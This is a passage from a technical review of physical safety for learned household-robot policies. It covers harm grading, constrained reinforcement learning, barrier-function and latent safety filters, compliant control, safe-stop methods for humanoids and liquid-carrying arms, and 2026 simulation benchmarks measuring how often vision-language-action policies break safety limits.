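| A robot carries cold water slightly too fast and spills none | Dangerous | 0 |
| A robot hands over hot tea too fast and seriously scalds a toddler | Dangerous | 5 |
| A robot bumps a table, and a pan of boiling water falls on a child behind it | Risky | 5 |
| An arm slowly pushes a frail woman, who falls and breaks her hip | Risky at most | 5 |

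The levels depend on which rule the robot broke, so the injury at a given level can range from none to the most severe. The woman's fall hardly fits any level, because the robot had no dangerous tool and kept to the speed limit, and the lowest level assumes that she was not there. A developer who worked through the levels from the top would fix the harmless knife violation before the fault that led to the broken hip.

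Huang and colleagues do recognise that the consequences of a violation vary with the scenario. Their levels are practical because a computer can assign them from a distance, a speed, the state of the gripper and a list of contacts, without predicting an injury. The three rules would work well as inputs to a specification that assigns the harm grade separately, according to the person, the body region and the object.

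*GuardianBench* (2026) comes closer to this. It scores the likelihood and severity of an accident that could result from the robot carrying out an instruction, each from 1 to 5. But it puts severe injury and costly damage to critical equipment at the same severity level. A specification for a home should grade property damage on a separate scale, so that a robot never treats a broken hip and an expensive repair as equal.

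### The tea-carrying robot

The following table applies the method to the robot in the narrow kitchen, with the toddler on the floor beside its path and the grandmother at the far counter. "Sourced" numbers come from a standard or a study. "Calculated" numbers follow from sourced formulas or thresholds and the assumptions in the earlier examples. "Chosen" numbers are only illustrations. Each limit's grade is the harm it is meant to prevent.

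| Person | Hazard | Grade | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | Hot tea spills on the child | 5 | Mug at least 1 m away (chosen); acceleration up to 1.2 m/s² (calculated); serious scald on at most 1 trip in 36.5 million (calculated) | Back away with the mug level and put it down out of the child's reach |
| Toddler | Arm bumps the face | 2 | 32 N, from the adult limit of 65 N (sourced) and a factor of 0.5 (chosen) | Stop, then draw the arm back slowly |
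| Grandmother | Arm bumps the chest | 2 | 110 N, the limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for an impact on the breastbone, stricter than ISO's 280 N (sourced) | Let the arm yield and keep the mug level |
| Grandmother | A push makes her fall | 5 | Robot speed up to 0.19 m/s at 0.75 m (calculated); a push may move her at up to 0.05 m/s (chosen) | Stop the base and hold still |
| Grandmother | Gripper traps her hand on the counter | 2 | 140 N (sourced); 0.23 m/s (calculated) | Lift the gripper straight up |
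| Grandmother | Mug is too hot to hold | 3 | Outside of a ceramic mug up to 56°C for one minute (sourced) | Put the mug on the counter and warn her |

The speed of 0.19 m/s is lower than the 0.26 m/s permitted at the same distance in the earlier example, because the robot has to brake gently to avoid spilling the tea.

In a kitchen aisle about 1.07 m wide, the robot can't keep the mug of tea 1 m from a toddler beside its path. If the closest approach would be 0.6 m, the distance margin is 0.6/1 − 1 = −0.4, so the robot puts the tea down on the near counter. It can then ask an adult to move the child, or pour the tea into a cup with a screw-on lid. If it tilts the closed cup over the sink and nothing leaks, it has direct evidence that the spill hazard is much smaller, and it can pass the toddler slowly under the remaining limits. If the drink were cold water, a temperature reading would remove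 the scald limits from the start.

The child may also lunge at the robot while it is still holding an open mug. Braking hard could spill hot tea on the child, and braking gently could let the robot bump the child. If both plans exceed a cap, the robot falls back on the strict ranking and brakes gently, because a painful bump is grade 2 and a serious scald is grade 5.

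## Making a learned policy keep to the limits

Writing down a limit does not change how a learned policy moves the robot, so developers have to enforce it. They can build the limit into the policy's training, check the policy's actions while the robot runs, or design the body and motors so that they cannot exceed it. A robot that carries tea past a toddler needs all three methods because they fail in different circumstances.

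### Training with a budget for violations

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, and the training procedure makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. A developer can discourage violations by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but then has to guess how large the penalty should be. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a budget instead:

maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

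J_r is the policy's average reward per task, J_c is its average safety cost per task, and b is the budget. The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It adjusts the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, and then updates the multiplier λ, which acts as the price of a violation:

λ ← max[0, λ + η(J_c − b)]

The penalty weight λ rises when the policy is over its violation budget and falls when it is under. If the budget is 2 violations per task, the policy averages 5, and the step size η is 0.1, then the update raises λ by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3.

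In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a VLA model that controls a mobile robot with an arm. They trained the model in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes and five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that have left the camera's view, crowded fragile objects, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. They counted each violation as 1 and set the limit at 20% of the total for a baseline trained only to complete tasks.

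| Task | Success, baseline | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, baseline | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%. (The paper gives the last figure as 9.0 in another table.) The rising penalty also worked better than a fixed one, since no fixed penalty that kept the policy within the cost limit achieved as high a success rate. SafeVLA's cost stayed low even when the robots were given impossible tasks, averaging 2.2 compared with 71.7 for the baseline.

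The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When the team trained the policy in single rooms without the special hazards, its safety cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. A policy learns to avoid the hazards it encounters in training, and none of the five hazards in SafeVLA involves a person.

The budget is also weak for a home. It is set relative to a careless baseline, so a robot can meet it and still commit eight violations each time it fetches something. Every violation has a cost of 1, so brushing a door frame counts the same as touching a lit stove. But the method allows several constraints at once, so a developer could give each harm grade its own cost, budget and multiplier.

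A policy that learns limits by trial and error has to break them during training, which rules out most training on real robots near people. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes constrained training inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot would observe after each action. The policy makes its mistakes in predicted scenes, but it can learn only about accidents that the world model predicts correctly.

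### Averages and rare injuries

A limit on the average harm score can allow rare, severe harm. Suppose a painful bump scores 1, a serious scald scores 500, and the limit is an average of 1 per task. A robot that bumps somebody once on every task meets the limit exactly, and so does one that scalds somebody on every 500th task and causes no other harm.

Tail-risk measures score the worst runs separately. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction q of runs. With q at 1%, the robot that bumps people has a CVaR of 1. Over 1,000 runs, the other robot's ten worst include two scalds, so its CVaR is 2 × 500/10 = 100. With a CVaR limit of 5, the first robot would pass and the second would fail. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the SafeVLA team) note in their survey of contact-rich tasks that such risk-aware limits can reduce rare but damaging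 spikes in force.

But estimating tail measures requires examples of the rare, severe outcomes in the tail. Under the earlier cap of one serious scald in 36.5 million trips, training would probably never include one. SafeVLA's longest training run, for example, lasted 25 million steps, and a single trip takes many steps. Developers can deliberately start simulations in dangerous positions, which helps with accidents they have thought of.

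### Filtering each action

In Brunke and colleagues' kitchen filter, which kept a cup of water away from books, the safety margin could shrink only slowly once it was small. Engineers call a margin h used in this way a control barrier function. In the simplest version, the filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ sets how fast the margin may shrink.

Take a robot moving straight towards a standing person at speed v, from a distance d. It should stop at least 0.3 m away, and can brake at up to a. The margin is the distance that would be left over if it braked now:

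h = d − 0.3 − v²/2a

If u is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(κh/v − 1)

The table applies this to a robot moving at 1 m/s with a full mug of tea. The mug limits the robot's braking to 1.2 m/s², and κ is 1 per second.

| Distance | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.28 m | Speeding up by at most 0.34 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.78 m | Braking at 0.26 m/s² or harder |
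| 1.0 m | 0.28 m | Braking at 0.86 m/s² or harder |
| 0.6 m | −0.12 m | Braking at 1.34 m/s² or harder, which would spill the tea |

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. If the policy proposes a steady speed at 1.5 m, the robot brakes gently instead. A margin that starts positive is guaranteed to stay positive if the model of the motion is accurate and a permitted action always exists.

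That second condition fails in the last row. If a child steps out 0.6 m ahead, the robot has no permitted action, and engineers call the filter infeasible. Braking as hard as the tea allows would stop the robot 18 cm from the child. If the same robot were carrying nothing and could brake at 3 m/s², it would still have a margin of 13 cm.

Motion involving contact does not meet the first condition. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that the equations of motion switch abruptly when a gripper goes from moving freely to touching, sticking or sliding, so a single smooth margin often stops being valid on contact. Barrier functions are therefore more dependable for keeping a distance than for limiting a force.

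### Learning the danger boundary from images

A formula for h exists when the hazard is a distance. Nobody has a formula for "the bottle is about to topple". A latent safety filter learns such boundaries from camera images. One network compresses the images into a list of numbers z, and another, the critic, estimates the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from there if it does its best to stay safe:

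V(z) = min{ h(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

The value of a state is either its own margin or the value of the best state the robot can reach next, whichever is lower. Suppose an arm is 6 cm from a bottle and moving so fast that even its best action leads to a collision. The margin h is still positive, but the value V is negative. The critic therefore learns to place the boundary at the last point where the robot can still avoid the collision. During operation, the filter carries out the policy's action if that action's estimated value is above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to a safer action.

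Ordinary latent filters learn one fixed limit. In August 2026, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a filter that also takes a written limit, such as "avoid the wine bottle" (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*). In simulation, an arm had to move a block past objects while avoiding the ones named. Without the filter, the controller did not account for the limits. It finished the task in all 50 scenes but hit a named object in 76% of them. The filter reduced collisions to 46%, but success also fell to 40%. In a table-wiping task, the filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

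Poor vision explains only part of this, because the learned boundary itself was also unreliable. When the filter received the exact position of every object instead of images, success rose to 60%, but collisions still occurred in 46% of the block-moving scenes.

The filter did respond to the wording. In a separate test, the arm touched objects that the limit did not mention in 74% of runs and forbidden objects in 26%. With objects absent from training, which a home is full of, these figures were 60% and 52%, so the filter hardly distinguished forbidden objects from the others.

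Training such a filter also requires a person or model to label the failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models as labellers, and the most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of failures. They did not test its successor, which scores much higher on following safety instructions. For now, the evidence supports using language-conditioned filters for mild harms at most. In both tasks, the filter cut the collision rate by less than half, far too little to enforce a cap on serious injury.

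### The body and the motors

All the filters above depend on sensors or a model of the scene, but a light, padded and yielding robot limits the force of a collision even if its cameras miss the person.

Compliant control makes an arm behave as if a spring joined it to its target position:

F = K(x_target − x) − D·dx/dt

K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the damping. Suppose the policy misjudges a toddler's position and sets a target 10 cm beyond the child's cheek. A stiff arm with K = 2,000 N/m would press with 200 N, and a soft one with K = 300 N/m would press with 30 N, just under the illustrative limit of 32 N. The controller can enforce that limit, F_max, whatever the policy proposes, by keeping the target within F_max/K of the arm. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that, for the same reason, most learning methods for contact tasks output positions, forces or stiffnesses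 and leave the motor torques to a conventional controller.

The soft arm sags by 3.3 cm under a 1 kg load unless the controller knows the load's weight. Compliance also limits only the steady push. The peak force of an impact depends mainly on the arm's mass and speed, and occurs before the motors can do much to reduce it.

A torque limit caps how hard each joint can turn, but the force at the hand also depends on the arm's posture. When the elbow is bent so that it sits 20 cm from the line between shoulder and hand, an elbow torque of 10 newton metres can push along that line with 50 newtons. When the arm is nearly straight, with the elbow 2 cm from the line, the same torque can push with 500 newtons. A home robot should therefore keep its elbows bent near people, or lower the torque limit as the arm straightens.

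Padding lets a robot move faster without exceeding the force limit in a collision. In the earlier example, a gripper with an effective mass of 5 kg could close at 0.23 m/s on a trapped hand with a tissue stiffness of 75 N/mm. Adding a pad with a stiffness of 10 N/mm lowers the combined stiffness to 8.8 N/mm and raises the permitted speed to 0.67 m/s. The pad compresses by 14 mm at the force limit, so a pad thinner than that would flatten completely and stop cushioning the hand. Halving the effective mass would raise the permitted speed by a further 41%.

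None of this prevents a scald or a cut, and a soft robot can still push a frail person over.

### More than one way to respond

Most industrial machines respond to danger by stopping, but a home robot needs a graded response that depends on what is going wrong.

| Response | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Somebody is near but not in the way | The robot may still be too fast for a child who steps out |
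| Soften the joints | Contact is likely | The arm sags and tilts the mug |
| Move away | The robot is pressing on somebody | It backs into another person |
| Set the load down | The object is more dangerous than the robot | It takes time and needs a clear surface |
| Stop and hold still | The robot is stable and touching nobody | Somebody walks into what it is holding |

Several of these can happen in sequence. When a toddler enters the kitchen, the robot with the tea can slow down at once, soften its free arm as the child approaches, and put the mug on the counter before it stops.

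*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a fixed order of fallbacks for when a robot has no permitted action left. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to reverse a short way to its last good state, then to find a new plan. If these fail, it asks a person to take over by remote control. This order assumes that a certified braking manoeuvre is safe in every state the robot may enter, which is hard to ensure in a home. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each fallback.

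*SafeLoop* (2026) compares responses in simulated manipulation tasks. Three of the four methods in the table monitor the policy and intervene when they detect a risk, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Method | Success | Body-level hazards | Object-level hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Monitor, then stop | 56.3 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
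| Monitor, then backtrack | 58.0 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| Risk-aware rollback | 59.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Stopping had the most object-level hazards. Risk-aware rollback had over a third fewer, but it had slightly more body-level hazards than stopping, so plain backtracking might still be the better choice under a specification where harm to people matters more than damage to objects.

### When stopping is dangerous

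A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that stopping such a robot too abruptly can knock it off balance. The robot also takes longer to stop while standing on one leg, so the protective distance has to allow for the slowest case. Once it has stopped, its software must keep it standing, and a fault then can still make it fall.

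Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define stoppability as the probability that a robot in state x will come to rest safely:

V_stop(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable stance in time, without a fall, collision or joint-limit violation)

Researchers replayed recorded states of a Unitree G1 humanoid in a simulator, triggered a stop from each one, and trained a network on the outcomes. Most states are easy, so the training concentrated on those where the network's errors were largest. On recordings of the real robot not used in training, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones.

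If the robot stops whenever the network classifies a state as unsafe, errors on safe states cause needless interruptions. Missed unsafe states are worse, because the robot carries on until it can no longer stop safely. In simulation, raising the floor's friction cut the share of unsafe states the network recognised from 89% to 75%, because feet that grip instead of slipping slightly can tip the robot over. A home robot faces a similar change in friction when it walks from a tiled kitchen onto a carpet.

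Sun and colleagues' network recognised over 99% of unsafe states in simulation at a stricter setting. They argue that this rate satisfies SIL 2, an industrial reliability class comparable to performance level d, but the rate alone cannot show that. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 2 is defined by dangerous failures per hour. Calculating that figure also requires knowing how often the robot enters unsafe states and how often its sensors and motors fail.

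A humanoid cannot always stop upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to choose between stopping and a controlled fall. The stopping controller stopped the robot upright in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starts from human movements. Its success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 m/s. The robot attempts a stop only if two separate estimates both predict that it will work. This rule wrongly allowed 3.9% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of all the stops it allowed succeeded.

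If all these figures describe the same starts, the rule also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. After each rejection the robot falls deliberately, and the fall controller damps the joints without controlling which way the robot falls. That may be acceptable in an empty test area, but a 30 kg robot falling beside a toddler could cause a grade 5 injury. A home humanoid should stay well below the speeds at which it has to choose between stopping and falling.

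A stop that avoids a collision can also scald someone by spilling hot liquid. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on a Franka arm carrying water in a container 8 cm wide. Their controller models the liquid as a pendulum. Twenty times a second, it plans the fastest stop over the next two seconds that keeps the liquid's tilt relative to the container within a limit, which they set at 5°.

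With water 6 cm deep and the arm moving at about 0.5 m/s, the controller stopped the arm in 0.99 s and tilted the water by 5.0°. Braking without the liquid model took 0.72 s and tilted the water by 26.4°. The mug in the earlier example has the same width and overflows at 14°, so the faster stop would have spilled the tea. But in the extra 0.27 s, someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s comes 43 cm closer. At another point in the arm's path, though, the two methods took almost the same time, 0.68 s and 0.70 s, and tilted the water by 5.7° and 8.9°.

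The method treats every direction as equally safe, so it could swing the container towards a person while stopping. It also assumes that the liquid is level when the stop begins and that the container has a simple shape. When Hynninen and Kyrki made the model's pendulum 50% too long, the tilt reached 7.7°. A home robot would have to estimate the shape and contents of every mug it picks up.

A robot that has trapped a person's hand should release the pressure at once by backing out the way it came, because stopping would prolong the harm. Suppose a gripper is pressing a hand against a worktop with 200 N when the robot freezes. That force is within ISO's limit for a brief impact, but after half a second the limit is 140 N and the robot is still pressing. Brakes and stiff gearboxes can also hold an arm in place when the power fails, so a person must be able to push the arm away or release it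 by hand.

Tsai and colleagues propose a test for all such cases. Testers would vary the load, floor grip, clearance and timing to find when a safe recovery is possible, and then let the robot decide when to act. The test would show whether a robot stops the same way with a full cup as with an empty one.

### Teaching the policy or filtering it

Researchers disagree about where most of the effort should go. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot runs. It proposes a constraint layer that needs no retraining, and reports that this layer improved obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17%. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark, found that more capable models were generally safer. It concludes that robots need better perception and control, not only filters added afterwards.

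Direct comparisons give conflicting results. In the SafeLoop results, the policy that relied on reinforcement learning had a lower success rate and more body-level hazards than any of the monitored ones. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) found an advantage for training. Its method uses a critic like the one in a latent filter, but only during training. In states the critic rates as safe, the policy learns from the task reward alone, and in all other states it learns only to get back to safety. The table shows the results on a navigation task from SafeVLA's benchmark, where a run counts as a success only if it has no violations.

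| Method | Success | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 |
| Barrier-function filter | 24% | 1.22 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.44 |

The filter had the lowest cost but prevented the robot from finishing most of its tasks. ShieldVLA's cost was 21% to 74% below SafeVLA's across all five simulated environments. Each team compared its own method with other people's, which may explain why their results disagree.

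Tayal and Nambi criticise SafeVLA for limiting only the average cost. Their own critic is based on the worst moment in a run, but it still averages over chance. If an action leads to a value of +1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −1 in the other, the critic's estimate is 0.998. This estimate can therefore hide a rare accident, just as a limit on average cost can.

The best argument for combining the two approaches is that a filter works worse the more the policy's proposed actions conflict with it. If the policy in the braking example always proposes going faster, the filter lets the margin shrink by 63% every second, so a margin of 78 cm is down to 4 cm after three seconds. If the person then leans 10 cm closer, the margin is negative and the filter has no permitted action left. A policy that had learned to slow down by itself would have left more room. In Tabbara and colleagues' hardest test,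 where the controller kept reaching for the wrong one of four blocks, the filter overrode 69% of its actions and the robot never finished the stack.

Training a policy with the filter switched on can make this worse. If the filter prevents every collision, the policy gets the same reward whether it slows down or the filter brakes for it. Developers should therefore penalize the policy each time the filter intervenes.

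The two layers also need separate sources of information. Tabbara and colleagues' filter uses the vision encoder of an existing VLA model, π0.5. If a robot's policy used the same encoder, the filter and the policy could both miss the same child in a dark hallway. A simple distance sensor could help the filter detect what the policy misses.

Training can prevent much of the harm in grades 1 and 2, because bumps and pinches can happen often enough in simulation for a policy to learn from them. Serious injuries are too rare for that, so preventing them depends on explicit limits in the filter, a body that cannot push hard and, when the robot is carrying tea, a lid on the cup.

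## How often learned policies break safety limits in simulated tests

Researchers usually use simulators to measure how often a policy breaks a safety condition, because a simulated robot can fail repeatedly without damaging anything. Several benchmarks from 2026 do this for VLA models and similar policies. In their main tests, the policies run without a safety filter, so the results show how many violations a filter would have to prevent.

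### Tasks completed unsafely

An unsafe success is a trial in which the robot completes its task but breaks a safety condition. Suppose a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, and a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot lifts the can without moving the bottle first, the bottle falls, but an ordinary benchmark still records a success because the can ends up on the plate.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks of this kind, each with a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way. In 27 tasks, the hazard exists at the start, as with the bottle. In 40, it arises during the motion, such as when the arm carries a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses. In the other 30, it results from how the robot leaves the objects. For example, an orange released too high above a plate can count as delivered and then roll away, so the simulation continues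 for five seconds after each success.

The team tested four policies on a simulated Franka arm, with 30 runs per task. Two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are VLA models. The other two, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy, also predict future states of the scene. The table shows the averages as percentages of all runs.

| Hazard | Task success | Unsafe success | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 30.5 | 26.7 | 91.8 |
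| During the motion | 34.8 | 17.7 | 67.9 |
| In the final state | 35.2 | 29.7 | 52.1 |
| All tasks | 33.7 | 23.9 | 69.7 |

About 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. For hazards present at the start, the share was 87%, which fits the earlier finding that planners often overlook how one object supports or contains another.

Every task behind these figures contains a trap, so the figures are not accident rates. Fan and colleagues instead added safety checks to existing benchmark tasks without changing the tasks. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. Many of these violations would hurt nobody, because pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm counts as a violation.

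More capable policies were not always safer. On LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 had a success rate almost 25 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

### Rules about order and time

Some actions are unsafe only because of what happened before them. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the ANNIE team, provides ten rule templates for such cases. One requires a grasp to stay stable until the robot releases the object. Another forbids a gripper that has touched raw food from touching a clean bowl until the gripper has been cleaned. A third lets the robot release an object into a cabinet only once the object is fully inside. The templates refer to properties such as "fragile" or "raw", so one rule can cover many objects.

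The team tested seven policies. On RoboCasa365, 29% to 42% of each policy's runs broke at least one rule, compared with 3% to 27% on LIBERO. Violations on RoboCasa365 also rose with task length, from about 3 per 100 opportunities in the shortest tasks to about 7.5 in the longest. Most household chores are long, so results from short tasks probably understate the risk.

### Simulated hands and people

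*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies near simulated people. Its benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups: safe grasping, interaction with a person, obstacles on a table, a hand holding an object in the robot's way, and dangerous instructions that the robot should refuse. Each group has three levels, with five tasks per level.

To produce training data, a person marked a few key poses for each task and a planner filled in the path between them. After checking the results, the team fine-tuned eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The demonstrations cover only levels 0 and 1 of the four physical groups, so level 2 tests the models in unfamiliar situations.

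In the interaction tasks, level 1 shifts the person and the objects, and level 2 rewords the instruction. In the hand-avoidance tasks, the hand stays still at level 0 and moves at level 1, and level 2 uses unfamiliar objects and hand poses. Any violation ends the run as a failure, so the success rates in the table (in percent) count only runs without violations as successes.

| Policy | Person, level 0 | Person, level 1 | Person, level 2 | Hand, level 0 | Hand, level 1 | Hand, level 2 |
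|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| π0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| UniVLA | 46.7 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | 81.3 | 83.3 | 59.3 | 44.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 69.3 | 80.7 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
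| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.0 |

In both groups, seven of the eight models did better at level 1 than at level 0. Difficulty therefore does not rise steadily with level, perhaps because each level has its own five tasks.

A run in this table can fail without a collision. At level 2 of the hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. Cui and colleagues found that many of the other failures came from running out of time, getting stuck or reaching for the wrong object. A planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87.0% of runs with no collisions, so most of these tasks have a safe solution.

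A collision rate of one in ten runs is still far too high for a robot working next to a person's hand, but training had already lowered it a great deal. In a separate comparison, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs without fine-tuning and in 60.3% after fine-tuning on demonstrations with no obstacles. Policies seem to need training examples that include obstacles.

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* measures contact force, which LIBERO-Safety does not report. In its simulation, a robot touches, pushes and scrubs a person lying on a nursing bed. The simulated person has soft tissue, and joints that move when pushed. To make the tissue realistic, the researchers pressed a real robot arm against a care manikin and matched the simulated force to the measured force. They set the force limits at 35% of the pain thresholds published by Behrens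 and colleagues, which gives 35 N for the person's arm and 21 N for the abdomen.

The most successful method used a language model to choose among scripted motions. It completed 72.9% of 140 runs, but only 56.4% while keeping the force within the limit. That share would rise to 72.1% if the limit were the full pain threshold and fall to 35.0% if it were a fifth of the threshold, so the robot's measured safety depends heavily on whom the limit is meant to protect. π0.5, which was not trained for this work, never touched the right part of the body and touched the wrong part in 30 runs.

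Other new tests include whole simulated people but provide less information about injury. *HRIBench* (2026) uses generated human motion and warns against treating its results as a real-world safety evaluation. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a coming collision, which is a different skill from moving safely.

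### Safety reminders in the prompt

Telling a robot to be careful is the easiest safety measure to try. Luo and colleagues tried a general reminder to work safely, then a specific one that described the hazard (such as the bottle on the can) and the precaution to take. Huang and colleagues tried a short and a long safety prompt on a version of GR00T N1.5. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Test | Prompt | Task success | Runs with a violation |
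|---|---|---|---|
| SafeStage | Task only | 33.7 | 69.7 |
| SafeStage | General reminder | 33.7 | 68.9 |
| SafeStage | Specific precaution | 22.0 | 71.6 |
| SafeManip | Task only | 43.9 | 71.8 |
| SafeManip | Short safety prompt | 26.4 | 69.4 |
| SafeManip | Long safety prompt | 6.9 | 65.1 |

The general reminder made almost no difference. The specific reminder reduced safe successes from 9.8% to 5.9% of runs. It lowered the violation rate for final-state hazards from 52.1% to 45.7%, but raised the rate for hazards during the motion from 67.9% to 77.9%. The long prompt in the other study cut violations by about a tenth and successes by more than four fifths.

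A likely reason is that these policies learned from short instructions, so a paragraph of warnings is unfamiliar input. Zhu and colleagues had much better results when they gave large general-purpose models a written safety policy, but they also added a second model that could reject each action. Manufacturers should not count a safety prompt as a protective measure for current VLA models.

### Counting violations or grading them

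The benchmarks record different things when a limit is broken.

| Benchmark | What counts as a violation | What it records about severity |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Safety | Forbidden contact, or gripper force above an unpublished limit | Nothing |
| SafeStage | Breaking the task's safety condition | Nothing |
| SafeManip | Breaking a rule about order or time | How long the violation lasts |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Too much force, tilt, slip, displacement or torque, or the arm touching itself | Depth of the worst violation, from 0 to 1 |
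| OopsieVerse | Damage to an object or the robot | Remaining health, from 100 to 0 |
| Assistive-care benchmark | Peak force above the limit for the body region | Force in newtons |

SafeStage counts a contact once its force exceeds 0.1 N, about the weight of two sheets of paper, for several frames. If the task forbids contact with an object, brushing it and smashing it count as the same violation.

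Yes-or-no scoring is practical because people can check it. Reviewers watched videos of 240 SafeStage runs and judged 96% of the violations the software flagged to be real. A reviewer can see that a bottle fell, but not whether a contact reached 150 or 250 N. However, yes-or-no scoring doesn't record how far a robot exceeded a limit, which is a serious loss of information for a home robot. Two policies that each break the force limit 100 times while handing over 1,000 objects get the same score, even if one exceeds the limit by much more.

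| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 900 | 900 |
| Pain without injury (grade 2) | 98 | 60 |
| Minor injury (grade 3) | 2 | 30 |
| Moderate injury (grade 4) | 0 | 10 |

Both policies have a violation rate of 10%, but policy B breaks a bone about once in 100 handovers. A third policy that caused brief pain 200 times and never injured anyone would rank below both, although most people would rather live with it than with policy B.

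The wording of a limit can also change the number of violations counted. In the stove test by Mensah and Kress-Gazit, most violations of the flat 140 N limit were brief rises in force, which their timed limit permits as long as the force stays below 280 N.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a health score. Every object, and the robot itself, starts at 100 and loses points at each time step:

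new health = old health − (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

The mechanical damage in one step is

d = Λ × max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0)

F₁ is the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock or a drop, and F₂ is the remaining force, as in squeezing. The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each force. Damage begins when the load, αF₁ + βF₂, passes the threshold E, and Λ sets how fast it builds up. For a plate, α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 50 and Λ = 10. If F₁ is 40 N and F₂ is 24 N, the load is 40 + 12 = 52, and the plate loses 10 × (52 − 50) = 20 points in that step.

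Thermal damage grows with each degree outside a safe temperature range, and fluid damage grows with the number of liquid particles touching the object. A laptop tolerates 20 particles, then loses 5 health points per step for each extra one. An object with several parts is assigned the lowest health among its parts.

The team ran GR00T without fine-tuning on eight tasks. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but in only 4% without damage. The graded score also distinguishes tasks with the same rate of safe success. GR00T safely picked up a scrubbing brush and safely turned on a stove in 8% of runs each, but average health was 85 in the brush task and 0.2 in the stove task.

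The scale is less gradual for fragile objects. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a Λ of 100, so a load of 16 destroys it in one step. Balaji and colleagues set the values by hand and describe the damage models as approximations.

OopsieVerse does not cover people, and its method of adding up damage would suit them badly because enough bruises could score the same as a broken hip. A version for people should record the worst harm grade in each run and the number of contacts at every grade.

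SafeVLA-Bench also shows that the frequency and severity of violations can differ in real policies. Fan and colleagues average severity over all runs, counting safe runs as zero, so dividing that average by the share of unsafe runs gives the average severity of a violation. This is 0.104/0.18 = 0.58 for VLA-Adapter, the safest policy on LIBERO, and 0.174/0.226 = 0.77 for OpenVLA-7B. Because the severity scale stops at twice the limit, these averages understate the hardest impacts.

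### Robots that do very little

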